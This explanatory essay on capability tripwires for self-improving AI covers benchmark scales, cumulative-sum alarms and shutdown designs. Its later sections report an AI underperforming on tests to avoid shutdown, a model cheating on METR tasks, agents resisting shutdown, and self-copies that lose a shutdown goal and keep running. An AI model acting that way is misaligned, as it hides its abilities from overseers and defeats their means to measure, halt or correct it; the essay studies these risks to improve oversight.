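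| Month | Errors per step | Success on a 50-step task | Steps completed at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 1 | 5% | 7.7% | 14 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 28.2% | 27 |
| 3 | 1.25% | 53.3% | 55 |

A tripwire that fires when the score rises by 20 points in a month would fire in the second month but not the first, although the AI improves by the same factor in each. The last column, a simple version of METR's time horizon, doubles every month. A strength of the time horizon is that it shows steady progress in avoiding mistakes as steady growth, because it measures how long a task can be before the AI fails half the time.

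*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) reported that small language models did no better than chance on tasks such as arithmetic, but performance rose sharply once models passed a certain size. The paper called these abilities "emergent", and they suggested that nobody could predict what a larger model would be able to do. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the scoring caused most of these jumps. Over 92% of the emergent abilities it examined in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring rules that gave no credit for a nearly right answer. When models were given partial credit for arithmetic, they improved smoothly with size.

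Later work found that partial credit doesn't remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until models predicted text well enough, then began to rise, even with continuous scoring. ARC Prize saw something similar in the ARC-AGI-3 games, where leading models usually play about as efficiently as people once they have worked out the rules.

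A jump caused by the scoring method can still have real consequences. If an attack on a computer network needs 50 correct steps, the network's defenders care about the rise in the AI's success rate from 0.5% to 60.5%. Accuracy per step would have warned them earlier, because it was already 90% when the AI almost never completed the attack. A developer can score both the steps and the whole task, but only if somebody has identified the steps in advance.

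### Well-specified tasks and ordinary work

METR's tasks have clear instructions, and software can mark most of the results. Ordinary research tasks are less clearly defined and harder to mark. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reported how often coding agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These figures imply a 50% horizon of very roughly two or three hours for such work, far below the 16 hours at which METR's tasks stop being reliable.

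At 80% success the gap is wider. Naam calculates a horizon of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, and says that estimates extrapolated from METR's results are 33 and 41 times as long. He concludes that the well-known charts are badly misleading about real work. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task, while a company's researchers already know their projects and finish sooner. But Naam estimates that this familiarity accounts for no more than about a tenfold difference.

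Because of the gap, a tripwire set at 16 hours has no fixed meaning. A developer might reach it now on METR's tasks, but not for a long time on OpenAI's own work. The average also hides large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. If the success rate at writing that code suddenly doubled, the overall average might move very little.

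METR has begun to test models on less structured work. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

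These tasks are closer to the judgement a self-improving AI would need to choose what to work on next. They also leave plenty of room to register a future gain. But METR's researchers had to read the proposed evaluations and judge their quality, so a tripwire that relied on this kind of test could act only as fast as people could mark the results.

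## What would a measure need to catch gains nobody expected?

Developers can't write a test for an ability they haven't thought of. They can only choose a measure that is likely to change when such an ability appears, because the same improvement also affects something they did test. The measure needs eight properties, each of which prevents a particular failure.

| Requirement | What goes wrong without it |
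|---|---|
| Breadth beyond a fixed list of skills | The system gains an ability that is not on the list, and its score stays level |
| No ceiling | The system already gets nearly everything right, so a further gain adds almost nothing |
| A stable unit | A change of scale makes steady growth look like a surge, or hides a real one |
| Credit for quality | Thousands of trivial changes set off the alarm, and a few brilliant ones don't |
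| Coverage of tools and copies | The bare model passes its test, then does far more in a better harness or as a thousand copies |
| Checks that are frequent relative to growth | The surge ends before the next test begins |
| Resistance to training on the test | The score rises although the ability hasn't, and people stop trusting the alarm |
| A stated margin of error | Nobody can tell a surge from a lucky run |

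The required frequency of checks depends on how much growth the developer will accept before an alarm. Suppose the developer will accept a fourfold rise, or two doublings, and needs four readings to be confident that the rise is real. The developer must then check at least twice per doubling, which means every six months if the system's ability doubles every year and every 12 hours if it doubles every day.

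### Breadth against speed

The most serious conflict is between breadth and frequent checking. Suppose a developer can run 400 questions in an hour, and the AI gets about half of them right. The overall score has a 95% margin of error of about 5 percentage points. But if the questions are split evenly among 40 skills, each skill gets only ten, and its score has a margin of error of about 31 points. If the AI's score on one skill rose from 50% to 80%, the developer couldn't rule out luck.

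Measuring every skill to within 5 points would take 400 questions per skill, or 16,000 questions and 40 hours in total. An AI whose ability doubled every day would become about three times as capable during the test.

The range of question difficulty causes a similar problem within a single skill. As the LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains, a test whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive to changes near that level and insensitive elsewhere. A test with a wide range of difficulty covers more levels but has few questions at each, so its results are noisy unless the total number of questions increases.

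A developer can reduce the conflict by choosing questions during the test. If the AI gets a question right, the next one is harder, so the test spends little time on questions that are far too easy or too hard. The developer can also combine a short hourly test with a broad weekly one, though a gain in a skill that only the broad test covers might go unnoticed for up to a week.

Stopping the AI during the broad test would remove the delay altogether, because the system couldn't change itself, and so couldn't grow, until the test ended. Yudkowsky's improvements counter could trigger each new test. But if a program that normally makes 1,000 improvements a day stopped after every 1,000 for a 40-hour test, it would spend more than three fifths of its time waiting.

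Other requirements also conflict. Removing the ceiling means adding harder tests, which can change the unit of measurement. Keeping tasks secret and frequently replacing them prevents training on the test, but the developer doesn't know how hard the new tasks are. Measuring what a system can do with the best available tools means changing the harness as tools improve, which makes new scores hard to compare with old ones.

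### A common scale for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to get breadth, a high ceiling and a stable unit together. It combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one number, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from item response theory, which education researchers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Its basic formula is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

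Here P is the chance that the AI gets an item right, θ is the AI's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is the slope, or how sharply the item separates weaker AIs from stronger ones. If ability equals difficulty, P is 50%. At a slope of 1, P is 73% when ability is one point above difficulty, 88% at two points, 95% at three and 98% at four.

Each point on a log-odds scale multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7, so a rise from 95% to 98% counts for as much as a rise from 50% to 73%. This properly credits gains near the top of a test, but those gains are hard to measure. On a test of 100 questions, the rise from 50% to 73% adds 23 correct answers, while the next point after 98% adds about one.

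Epoch AI applies the formula to whole benchmarks, with P as the expected score. Its *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4 points on the index. ARC-AGI, which grew out of Chollet's puzzles, has a much steeper slope than WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at 140 points | 39% | 25% |
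| Expected score at 145 points | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at 150 points | 59% | 72% |
| Points needed to go from 20% to 80% | About 35 | About 13 |

A tripwire needs both a benchmark like ARC-AGI, which is better at distinguishing two AIs whose ability is close to the benchmark's difficulty, and one like WeirdML, which is useful over a wider range of ability.

### Joining new tests to old ones

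The scale can outlast any single test because AIs that take two tests link them. Suppose an old test has a difficulty of 0, a new one has an unknown difficulty, and both have a slope of 1. An AI scores 73% on the old test, so its ability is 1. It scores 27% on the new test, so that test's difficulty is one point above the AI's ability, or 2. If a later AI takes only the new test and scores 50%, its ability is also 2, and the formula predicts that it would have scored 88% on the old test.

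In practice the slopes are unknown too, and a computer estimates all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The scores covered only about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark, but they were enough to put every model on one scale. The most capable models had been gaining 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale, and 100 random selections of the benchmarks gave similar rates, mostly between 0.43 and 0.64.

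The links are weakest just above the level of the best current AI. Nearly every model scores close to zero on a new, hard benchmark, so we can't tell from the scores how difficult it is. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. A surge would take an AI into this part of the scale, where the same score could correspond to quite different abilities.

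The index can also fail to score a very capable AI. Epoch AI points out that the index, like chess ratings, has no maximum, but its method includes a model only if at least four of the model's scores lie between 10% and 90%. By the formula, an AI would pass 90% on ARC-AGI at about 156 points and on WeirdML at about 173. An AI that passed 90% on every test would get no value, however large its jump. A tripwire based on such an index would have to treat a missing value as an alarm.

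The unit is stable only by convention. If every ability and difficulty doubles and every slope halves, the formula predicts the same scores, so the developer has to fix the scale. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and says it may revisit these points. The S-shaped curve is also a choice. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fitted the data equally well. The two curves space abilities differently near the ends of a test, so the scores alone don't determine which gains are equal.

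Ho and colleagues try to interpret the unit by comparing it with METR's time horizons. In their data, each additional unit of ability corresponds to a time horizon about 40 times as long. The match is close, with the scale accounting for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, but the data come from models that people built in broadly similar ways. A system that had redesigned itself might not follow the same pattern.

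### An ability on no test

A computer estimates θ entirely from test scores. If an AI learns to persuade people far better than before and no test involves persuasion, every score stays the same, and so does θ. Better statistical methods can't help, because the data contain no information about the new ability.

Even when one test covers the ability, averaging can almost hide the gain. Suppose an AI takes 41 tests, each with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, and scores 50% on all of them. Its score on one test then jumps to 98%, while the others stay the same. Its average score rises to just over 51%, and θ rises from 0 to about 0.05. Based on that one test alone, θ would rise by nearly four points. Epoch AI likewise warns that a highly specialised model may get a low index value despite being very capable in its field.

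The weight a skill gets also depends on how people happened to divide the tests. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its influence, even with the same questions.

The best argument for a single scale is that abilities tend to rise together. For benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues' single number accounted for an average of 81% of the variation in results. If this continued during a surge, an AI that became much better at something untested would probably also improve on several tested abilities, so a broad gain in reasoning would be hard to miss.

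The pattern already has exceptions. Ho and colleagues cite an analysis of much the same data that found a second dimension, "Claudiness". It combines strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, and is common in Anthropic's Claude models. Another LessWrong post, *A four axis bayesian epoch capabilities index with human*, adds results from people. Some tests are trivial for people and hard for AIs, so no single order of difficulty fits both. The post therefore gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. Estimating abilities separately would make a narrow gain easier to notice, but each estimate would rest on fewer scores and have a wider margin of error, and none would capture an ability that the tests don't measure.

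### Fresh and withheld tasks

If an AI improves itself by trying to raise a test score, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did, that score is no longer a fair measure of its general ability. A tripwire for such a system needs different tests, which neither the system nor its training process can use.

Ho and colleagues looked for signs that developers had trained their models towards well-known tests by comparing nine benchmarks that leading companies had reported in public with ten that no company had. Models came out only 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, equivalent to two or three months of progress, and a gap that small could easily be chance. This is mildly reassuring about ordinary releases, but a system that made thousands of changes a day and kept whichever ones raised its score on a tripwire's test would be optimizing for that test much more heavily.

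A developer can generate new tasks automatically, such as mazes with new layouts or programs with newly planted bugs. The AI can't memorise the answers, but it can still get better at mazes without getting better at anything else. To detect that, the developer also needs kinds of task that the AI has never seen. These are expensive, and frequent checks use them up. A 400-question test would need 146,000 new questions a year if it were run daily, and about 3.5 million if it were run hourly.

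Batches of new tasks can vary in difficulty, and an easy batch would look like a gain in ability. The simplest remedy is to also give each batch to an old version of the system that no longer changes. If the old version suddenly does better, the batch is easier, but if only the current version does better, it has probably improved. The same method is used to link new benchmarks to old ones. It roughly doubles the cost of each test if both versions cost the same to run.

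Fresh tasks still depend on somebody's idea of what to test. Open-ended tasks can reveal more, because a system with an unexpected skill may find a use for it. A developer might ask an AI to earn as much money as it can in a simulated economy and measure only the result. If the AI became much better at persuasion, its profits might rise even if nobody had thought to test that skill. But profits would also vary a lot by luck, and a large improvement in the AI's biology skills would not affect them unless the simulation included biology.

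### Forecasts and surprises

Another approach is to forecast each score and raise an alarm when the result is far above the forecast. This helps with the jump on one test out of 41. The overall scale hardly moves, but the formula predicts 51% on that test and the AI gets 98%, so a tripwire that monitored these differences as well as θ would fire.

Real models already differ from the forecasts in recognisable ways. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall ability predicted, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which involves images, Gemini models tended to beat the prediction and several Claude models fell short. A developer would have to allow for such consistent strengths and weaknesses before treating a difference as a surprise.

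A real surprise occurred in late 2024. Ho and colleagues show that a straight-line forecast made that September would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress. They attribute the difference to reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem at length before answering. They chose the date with hindsight, just before these models appeared, which gave the forecast the worst possible timing. The error was still small enough that an alarm set to ignore small errors might not have fired.

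They also tested a program that detects faster progress automatically. It fits two straight lines to the abilities of the leading models and raises an alarm if the second is at least twice as steep as the first. In simulated data where progress suddenly doubled in speed, it usually took two to three months to detect the change. Noise affected detection time more than the size of the acceleration did. Raising the noise from half to four times the usual level made detection take about four times as long, while a fourfold acceleration was detected only slightly sooner than a twofold one.

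When the simulated trend did not change, the program raised a false alarm in 38% of cases on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the period. On real data, it found that progress sped up in about April 2024, from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. That is 1.95 times as fast, just below the limit of 2, so it would not have raised an alarm. Ho and colleagues recommend using the method to flag cases that deserve investigation, and suggest looking for more principled methods in research on sequential testing.

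Forecasts can also adapt too quickly. Suppose an AI's ability grows by 5% in one week, then 6%, then 7%, and the developer always expects the latest rate to continue. Every forecast is wrong by only one percentage point, even after the growth rate has reached 50% a week. The developer therefore needs a second forecast, based on a fixed early period, to measure how far the system has departed from its original trend.

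### Signals from inside the model

A developer can also measure quantities inside the model instead of its answers to questions. The easiest to measure is how well the model predicts text during training. Developers can track this continuously with almost no extra computation, and it reflects every subject in the training data, so it largely avoids the conflict between breadth and frequent checks. It may also give early warning of new abilities, since Du, Zeng and colleagues found that some appear only after a model's predictions reach a certain accuracy.

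A small improvement in a model's prediction score can come with a large change in what the model can do, and nobody can tell from the score which ability is about to appear. The score also stays the same if the system rewrites its harness or makes more copies of itself.

A more ambitious method would record the patterns of activity inside the model as it works and raise an alarm when they differ greatly from earlier ones. This could in principle detect an ability that nobody had named, but a new pattern might also come from an unfamiliar subject, a different language or a harmless change in how the model stores information. A self-improving system might also change its internal structure so often that the developer would have no stable pattern to compare it with. The alarm would therefore be more useful as a reason to run further tests than as a trigger for shutdown.

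### Adding up the evidence

Any of these measures produces a series of noisy readings. If the developer reacts to each reading separately, a limit high enough to avoid constant false alarms will miss a run of moderately high readings that together are strong evidence. The cumulative-sum chart, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954 for inspecting industrial production, solves this by keeping a running total:

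S = max(0, S + x − k)

x is the latest surprise, measured in standard deviations, and k is an allowance that the developer subtracts each time. The alarm sounds when the total, S, exceeds a limit, h. In normal times x averages zero, so subtracting k keeps pulling S down, though never below zero. Only a run of high readings, or one extremely high reading, can push S above h.

Suppose a developer tests an AI every day and records its ability in doublings. The AI normally changes very little from day to day, but random error gives the measured daily change a standard deviation of half a doubling. If a surge begins and ability doubles every day, each day's change is about two standard deviations above normal. With k at 0.5 and h at 5, the total grows by 1.5 a day.

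| Daily check | Surprise (x) | Running total (S) | Growth since the surge began |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 times |
| 2 | 2 | 3.0 | 4 times |
| 3 | 2 | 4.5 | 8 times |
| 4 | 2 | 6.0 (alarm) | 16 times |

The chart triggers an alarm on the fourth check, when the AI is already 16 times as capable as before. Real readings would vary around 2, so the alarm might come a little earlier or later.

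Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, a set of university lecture slides, gives a formula for the average number of checks between false alarms:

(e^(2k(h + 1.166)) − 2k(h + 1.166) − 1) / (2k²)

At k = 0.5 and h = 5, this comes to about 938 checks between false alarms, or one false alarm every two and a half years with daily tests. A version of the same formula gives an average of 3.9 checks to detect the surge. An alarm that fired whenever a single reading was more than three standard deviations above normal would take 6.3 checks on average and give a false alarm every 741 checks. This simpler alarm is still good at catching sudden large jumps, and Bourazas notes that people often run both together.

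Raising h makes false alarms rarer but lets the AI grow further before the alarm. In the table, k stays at 0.5 and the assumed surge is the same.

| Limit (h) | Average time between false alarms, with daily checks | Check on which the surge sets off the alarm | Growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 39 days | Second | 4 times |
| 3 | 119 days | Third | 8 times |
| 5 | 2.6 years | Fourth | 16 times |
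| 8 | 52 years | Sixth | 64 times |

Raising h from 2 to 8 makes false alarms nearly 500 times rarer and adds only four days to the delay. Most factories would gladly accept that extra delay, but an AI that doubles its ability every day would grow another sixteenfold in those four days.

The developer can also adjust k. The best value is half the size of the shift the chart should detect, and Bourazas cites a proof that no other chart with the same rate of false alarms detects a shift of that size faster on average. For the surge in the example, k should therefore be 1. With h at about 2.7, the chart would then fire on the third check and still average about 1,000 checks between false alarms. But choosing k this way requires knowing how fast the surge will be, and a chart set for a fast surge would be slower to detect a gradual one.

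The precision of the test matters even more. If the random error were a full doubling instead of half a doubling, the same surge would be only one standard deviation above normal. At the original settings, the chart would take about ten checks to trigger, and by then the AI would be about a thousand times as capable.

More frequent checks don't automatically solve this. If the developer tests every six hours with equally large errors, ability grows by only a quarter of a doubling between checks, or half a standard deviation. The allowance, k = 0.5, cancels that growth exactly, so the total has no tendency to rise. To benefit, the developer has to make each test more precise or lower k, and lowering k causes more false alarms unless the developer also raises h.

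These calculations assume that the errors are independent and that their size stays the same, but neither is certain for AI tests. An unusually easy batch of tasks or a change to the harness could raise several readings in a row. In one of Bourazas's examples, a chart that should average 200 checks between false alarms averages only 38 when each reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before. In another, the same chart fires after about 15 checks when the readings become twice as scattered around the same average. The usual remedy for correlated readings is to forecast each one from those before it and chart only the forecast errors.

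### Why most alarms are false

Even a good alarm will usually be wrong if the event it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a particular system will begin a takeoff in the coming year, and the chart is certain to detect it. With daily checks, k at 0.5 and h at 5, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year without a takeoff is about 32%. Imagine 10,000 such systems. About 100 have a takeoff and set off a real alarm. Of the other 9,900, about 3,190 have a false one. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real:

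0.01 × 1 / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.322) = 3%

About 97% of the systems that set off an alarm have no takeoff. If the developer raises the limit, h, to 8, the chance of a false alarm in a year falls to about 2%, but nearly two thirds of the alarms are still false. Most alarms would be real only if the limit were even higher, which would mean a longer delay, or if takeoffs were common.

The 1% is invented, and people who disagree about the likelihood of a takeoff will draw different conclusions from the same alarm. Someone who puts the yearly chance at 10% should think that about one alarm in four is real, while someone who puts it at one in 10,000 should think that about one in 3,200 is.

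A 3% chance that a takeoff began within the last four days is still a good reason to act. On an ordinary day that chance is about 1 in 9,000, so the alarm raises our estimate more than 200-fold.

The developer can then run further tests that would be too slow or expensive to run every day. Suppose a follow-up test gives a positive result in 95% of real takeoffs and 5% of false alarms. One positive result raises the chance of a takeoff from 3% to 37%, and a second raises it to 92%. This works only if the tests' errors are independent. If an error in the harness caused the first alarm, another test in the same harness may repeat it.

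## What happens after the tripwire fires, and would the AI cooperate?

When a tripwire fires, the system halts, and the developer has a record of what it was doing and must decide whether to continue. The halt is useful only to the extent that people learn from it. The tripwire also works only if the AI has neither hidden its growth nor prevented the shutdown, and both become harder to rule out as the AI becomes more capable.

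### What a halt buys

In *Superintelligence 13*, Katja Grace objects that a tripwire only delays matters while less careful projects catch up. Her objection applies to any safeguard that stops a single system. She compares such safeguards to a slowdown in AI research, which gives people time to look for a solution but doesn't provide one.

A project's lead over its rivals limits how long it can halt without losing that lead. Suppose a careful project is six months ahead of a rival that has no tripwire. A two-month halt leaves it four months ahead, and three such halts use up the lead. If takeoffs are rare, all three alarms were probably false, so the project could lose its lead without having prevented anything. In the discussion below Grace's post, a political scientist complains that people who write about controlling AI keep using the word "we", as if every developer would behave the same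 way.

Grace thinks her own objection may be too pessimistic. An AI under control might be almost as useful as an uncontrolled one that shared its makers' goals, or it might at least help its makers reach a more stable situation. The developers can also study the halted system. A recording of a real surge would show which measurements rose first, which would help them and others set better thresholds. But this benefits the world only if the rivals use the results.

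### Who restarts the system, and on what evidence?

In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer (2026) argues, like Bostrom, that restarting makes sense only if the developers have studied what happened and learned something that justifies continuing. Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, fears a race in which developers repeatedly make the safeguard harder to trigger and accept a little more risk each time. He expects that a dangerous ability nobody anticipated will eventually appear, even if developers deal with the ability that caused each shutdown.

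The risk of restarting without investigation adds up over repeated alarms. In the earlier example of a cumulative-sum chart, each alarm had about a 3% chance of being real. If a team restarted after 20 such alarms without investigating any of them, there would be about a 46% chance that at least one had been a real takeoff. One negative result from the follow-up test in that example would lower the chance of a takeoff from 3% to about 0.16%. A developer could decide how low this chance must be for a restart before an alarm occurs, when nobody is impatient to resume work.

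Someone still has to run and interpret the test. Yudkowsky and Bostrom both leave the investigation to the project's own programmers, who know the system best but also have the most to gain from a restart. A government agency of the kind Hibbard wanted would have less to gain, but it would need the developer's records and probably the developer's help to understand them. Conitzer asks who should set up the safeguard but does not answer the question.

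The pressure to restart also depends on how many people rely on the system. Conitzer imagines an AI suddenly shutting down after a society has come to depend on it, perhaps for its survival. People might be able to go back to an earlier version, but if a widely publicised discovery had made the shutdown possible, the earlier versions might soon shut down too.

### When the AI can affect the measurement

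Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, point out that a dangerous AI may realise that people are testing it and imitate a safe one so that they release it. An able AI could similarly score below its real ability if a high score would lead to a shutdown. Asking more questions reduces random error but doesn't solve this, because an AI that deliberately gets half the hard questions wrong can do so on 40,000 questions as easily as on 400.

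GPT-5.6 Sol, a recent model, made its own score hard to interpret by cheating rather than underperforming. Its estimated time horizon varied by a factor of more than 20, depending on how METR counted the cheating. This doesn't show that the model was trying to avoid a safeguard, but it does show that a model's conduct during a test can greatly affect the result.

The AI may also interfere with the shutdown. Yudkowsky thought that a fairly mature AI might notice that it had been off for eight hours and regard this as a problem. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems about agents that satisfy innocent-looking conditions. The theorems suggest that such agents will often try to stop people from pressing a shutdown button, or to get them to press it, even if this means giving up something else they value.

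It is hard to make an AI indifferent to shutdown because a small change can make it prefer one option. Suppose an AI values carrying on and shutting down equally, at 100 points each. If its work goes slightly better and carrying on becomes worth 101, it has a reason to resist shutdown, and if the work goes slightly worse and carrying on falls to 99, it has a reason to seek shutdown.

### Controlled ascent as the AI's own goal

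Yudkowsky concluded in 2001 that once an AI reaches a certain level of maturity, a safeguard has to make sense in terms of the AI's own goals. The AI he had in mind wants to improve itself only because it expects to become better at benefiting people. Under the safeguard called controlled ascent, it also believes that too much improvement without outside guidance could make it worse at benefiting them. The AI keeps track of how much it has changed and how much guidance its programmers have given it. When its growth gets too far ahead of their guidance, further growth becomes undesirable by its own standards.

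In his example, further long-term growth is normally worth +1,000 to the AI. After 50,000 unreviewed improvements, the value of further growth drops to −100, so the AI stops anything it was doing purely for growth and calls the programmers. If the count reaches 51,000 anyway, the value drops to −10,000 and the AI suspends itself until they arrive. An action that also contributed 500 to some other goal would still be worthwhile after the first limit, but not after the second. Improvements from before the halt keep their value, so the AI has no reason to undo them.

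An AI with this goal could make up for some of the counter's blind spots. The counter records only the kinds of change its designer listed, but an AI that understood the purpose of the count could notice other improvements building up in its code and report them. None of the outside measurements in the previous section can do that, but these reports depend entirely on the AI's honesty and on how well it understands itself.

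Yudkowsky thinks the AI could accept a temporary delay, but probably not a permanent one or a series of delays that it attributed to its programmers' loss of nerve. He also expects that a sufficiently advanced AI could predict everything its programmers would say, so it would learn nothing new by waiting for them. Because an AI might believe too early that it had reached this stage, he would have it treat its predictions as too uncertain to replace real guidance. He argues that a constantly improving system loses little by waiting to make sure.

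Yudkowsky also recognises that the idea is somewhat circular. An AI that could work out for itself why it should slow down would probably understand its goals well enough to come through a takeoff safely at any speed, so it would no longer need the safeguard. He answers that a less advanced AI can accept the reason from its programmers even if it couldn't have discovered it alone. It needs only to believe that it may be mistaken and to treat what they tell it as evidence about what its goals should be.

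This answer works for AIs that can accept the reason but couldn't have found it, and nobody has shown how long a rapidly improving AI would stay in that range. It also assumes that the AI's goals are roughly right. An AI with different goals could understand the argument and have no reason to act on it. Controlled ascent could therefore help with a well-disposed AI that is growing too fast, but the developer would first have to know that it was well disposed.

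### An AI that tries to switch itself off

Another approach is to give the AI a reason to set off the tripwire. The philosophers Goldstein and Robinson propose an AI whose only final goal is to shut down. Its surroundings prevent this until it develops a dangerous ability, which it then uses to switch itself off. Developers worried about hacking could put the off button in a safe with a cryptographic lock, and those worried about internet access could put the shutdown instructions on a website. In the meantime, the AI does useful work because the developers promise to let it shut down in return.

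These designs rely on whether the AI can reach its off switch instead of measuring its intelligence, so developers don't need to find a unit of intelligence or decide how fast is too fast. They also don't have to wait for the next test, because the AI has a reason to try again whenever it improves. But they still have to decide which abilities to guard against, because a switch that can be reached only by hacking won't detect a gain in persuasion.

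*Mr. Meeseeks as an AI capability tripwire*, a 2023 LessWrong post by Eric Zhang, is named after a cartoon character whose ultimate goal is to stop existing. Zhang's AI has the goal of doing the task its operators give it, but its stronger goal is to shut down, which it can do by solving a "tripwire problem". The problem has to be hard enough that the AI normally works on its task, but easy enough that the AI would solve it long before becoming dangerous. Zhang suggests using several problems, including one just outside the subject the AI is supposed to work on and one it can see only if it understands its own situation. He admits that there may be no suitable problem, because any problem might be either so easy that every useful AI could solve it or so hard that an AI able to solve it might already be out of control.

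Conitzer proposes two barriers, one inside the other, with an off button between them. The inner barrier is just strong enough that the developers would worry if the AI got through it, and the outer one is as strong as they can make it. He argues that nobody would create a dangerous AI if four conditions held.

| Condition | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| For every dangerous set of abilities, a lower set is enough to get through the inner barrier | The developers didn't foresee the danger, so they provided no matching way out |
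| The developers test an AI between those two levels before trying a stronger one | Ability jumps from below the lower level to the dangerous one |
| That AI immediately gets out and presses the button | It has learned a different goal, or it delays in order to finish its task |
| The developers then stop creating stronger AIs | They strengthen the inner barrier and carry on |

Suppose an AI needs to score 6 in both hacking and persuasion to get through the inner barrier, and becomes dangerous at 9 in both. An AI that scores 7 in both would press the button and warn the developers, but if an AI's scores jump straight from 5 to 9, the developers get no warning. Conitzer's conclusion follows from his conditions, but those conditions rule out the unexpected abilities and sudden jumps that make a tripwire necessary. He calls the conditions strong assumptions and recommends the method only as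 an addition to other safeguards.

### What could go wrong with a shutdown goal

An AI that wants to shut down may find it easier to misbehave until people switch it off than to finish a difficult task. Readers of Goldstein and Robinson's draft of *Shutdown-Seeking AI*, which appeared on LessWrong in 2023, pointed out that this removes an ordinary deterrent, since most AIs would lose something if people switched them off for making threats, but this one would get what it wanted. The draft argued that successful manipulation would lead only to a shutdown, not to significant harm.

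In the published paper, Goldstein and Robinson consider more carefully how such an AI could become either unsafe or useless. They suggest answering misbehaviour with a slow shutdown, in which the developers reduce the AI's computing power until it is almost off but can't speed up the shutdown. The AI would then reach its goal sooner by doing the work. If this fails, the developers can adjust the next version and try again. The plan is reasonable as long as the failures are harmless, but it could easily turn into the series of restarts that Conitzer warns about.

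The possibility of a restart can also affect what the AI does before it shuts down. An AI that wants to stay off permanently has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it back on, which could endanger the people who might do so. If it wants only a temporary shutdown, it has a reason to protect itself while it is off. Either behavior would cause trouble for developers who hoped to study the AI and perhaps run it again.

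It is also unclear what shutting down would mean for an AI that runs as many copies or trains new versions of itself. When a reader of the draft raised this, one author suggested that some agents could count as off once they stopped adding to their memory. That might work for a single agent, but the reader also raised an objection that matters more for self-improving AI. Versions that keep the shutdown goal switch themselves off, so any version that loses the goal will outlast them. If 999 out of 1,000 new versions keep the goal and manage to shut down, the one that lost the goal will still be running.

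Developers may also be unable to reliably instil the goal of shutting down. Goldstein and Robinson would reward the AI in training whenever it pressed a shutdown button. They acknowledge that it might learn to value pressing the button and then disable the shutdown so that it could keep doing so. A commenter on Eric Zhang's post argued that developers with enough control to avoid such mistakes could simply give the AI the goals they wanted. Zhang replied that shutting down is a much simpler goal than human values. He also lists the moral objection that an AI which doesn't want to exist might suffer, if it has experiences.

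The same commenter suggested a more modest use, as a fire alarm. Developers would train a series of increasingly able AIs whose only goal is to shut down. If one succeeded, they would know not to build anything more able until they could align it, meaning give it the goals they intended. Zhang agreed that this was better because it required fewer assumptions. Goldstein and Robinson similarly suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs to test the development process, then giving the finished products other goals. This avoids selling products that keep trying to switch themselves off, but those products lack the tripwire.

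### Would an AI want a stronger successor?

So far, this discussion has assumed that an AI will improve itself if it can. Two scholars doubt this, because a stronger AI could threaten the AI that created it just as it could threaten people.

Gans (2018), in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, uses an economic model in which the strong can take whatever they like from the weak. The model includes an AI whose goal is to make paperclips and which starts with no power. Gans assumes that this AI can improve only by switching on other, specialised AIs, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. Such a specialist would take everything, including the resources the first AI needs to make paperclips, so the first AI never switches it on. It would still switch on specialists in research, because they have no power to take anything from it. So even if Gans is right,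 a system could still become much more intelligent, and a tripwire would have growth to detect.

Gans raises the main objection to his argument in his own paper. If an AI can improve itself directly and keep its original goals, it doesn't have to create a rival, and the danger returns. He says he can't determine in the paper whether an AI could do this.

*AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (Salib, 2024) argues that an AI would find it difficult to pass its goals on to a more capable successor. An AI often learns a goal slightly different from the one its makers rewarded. In an experiment the paper cites, developers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which required a key. Keys were scarce in training, so the AI learned to collect all of them. It kept doing so in a new setting with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless. An AI that trained a stronger successor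 with the same reward couldn't be sure that the successor would learn the same goal. Exact copies might also threaten the AI, since an AI that values only its own output would compete with each copy for resources.

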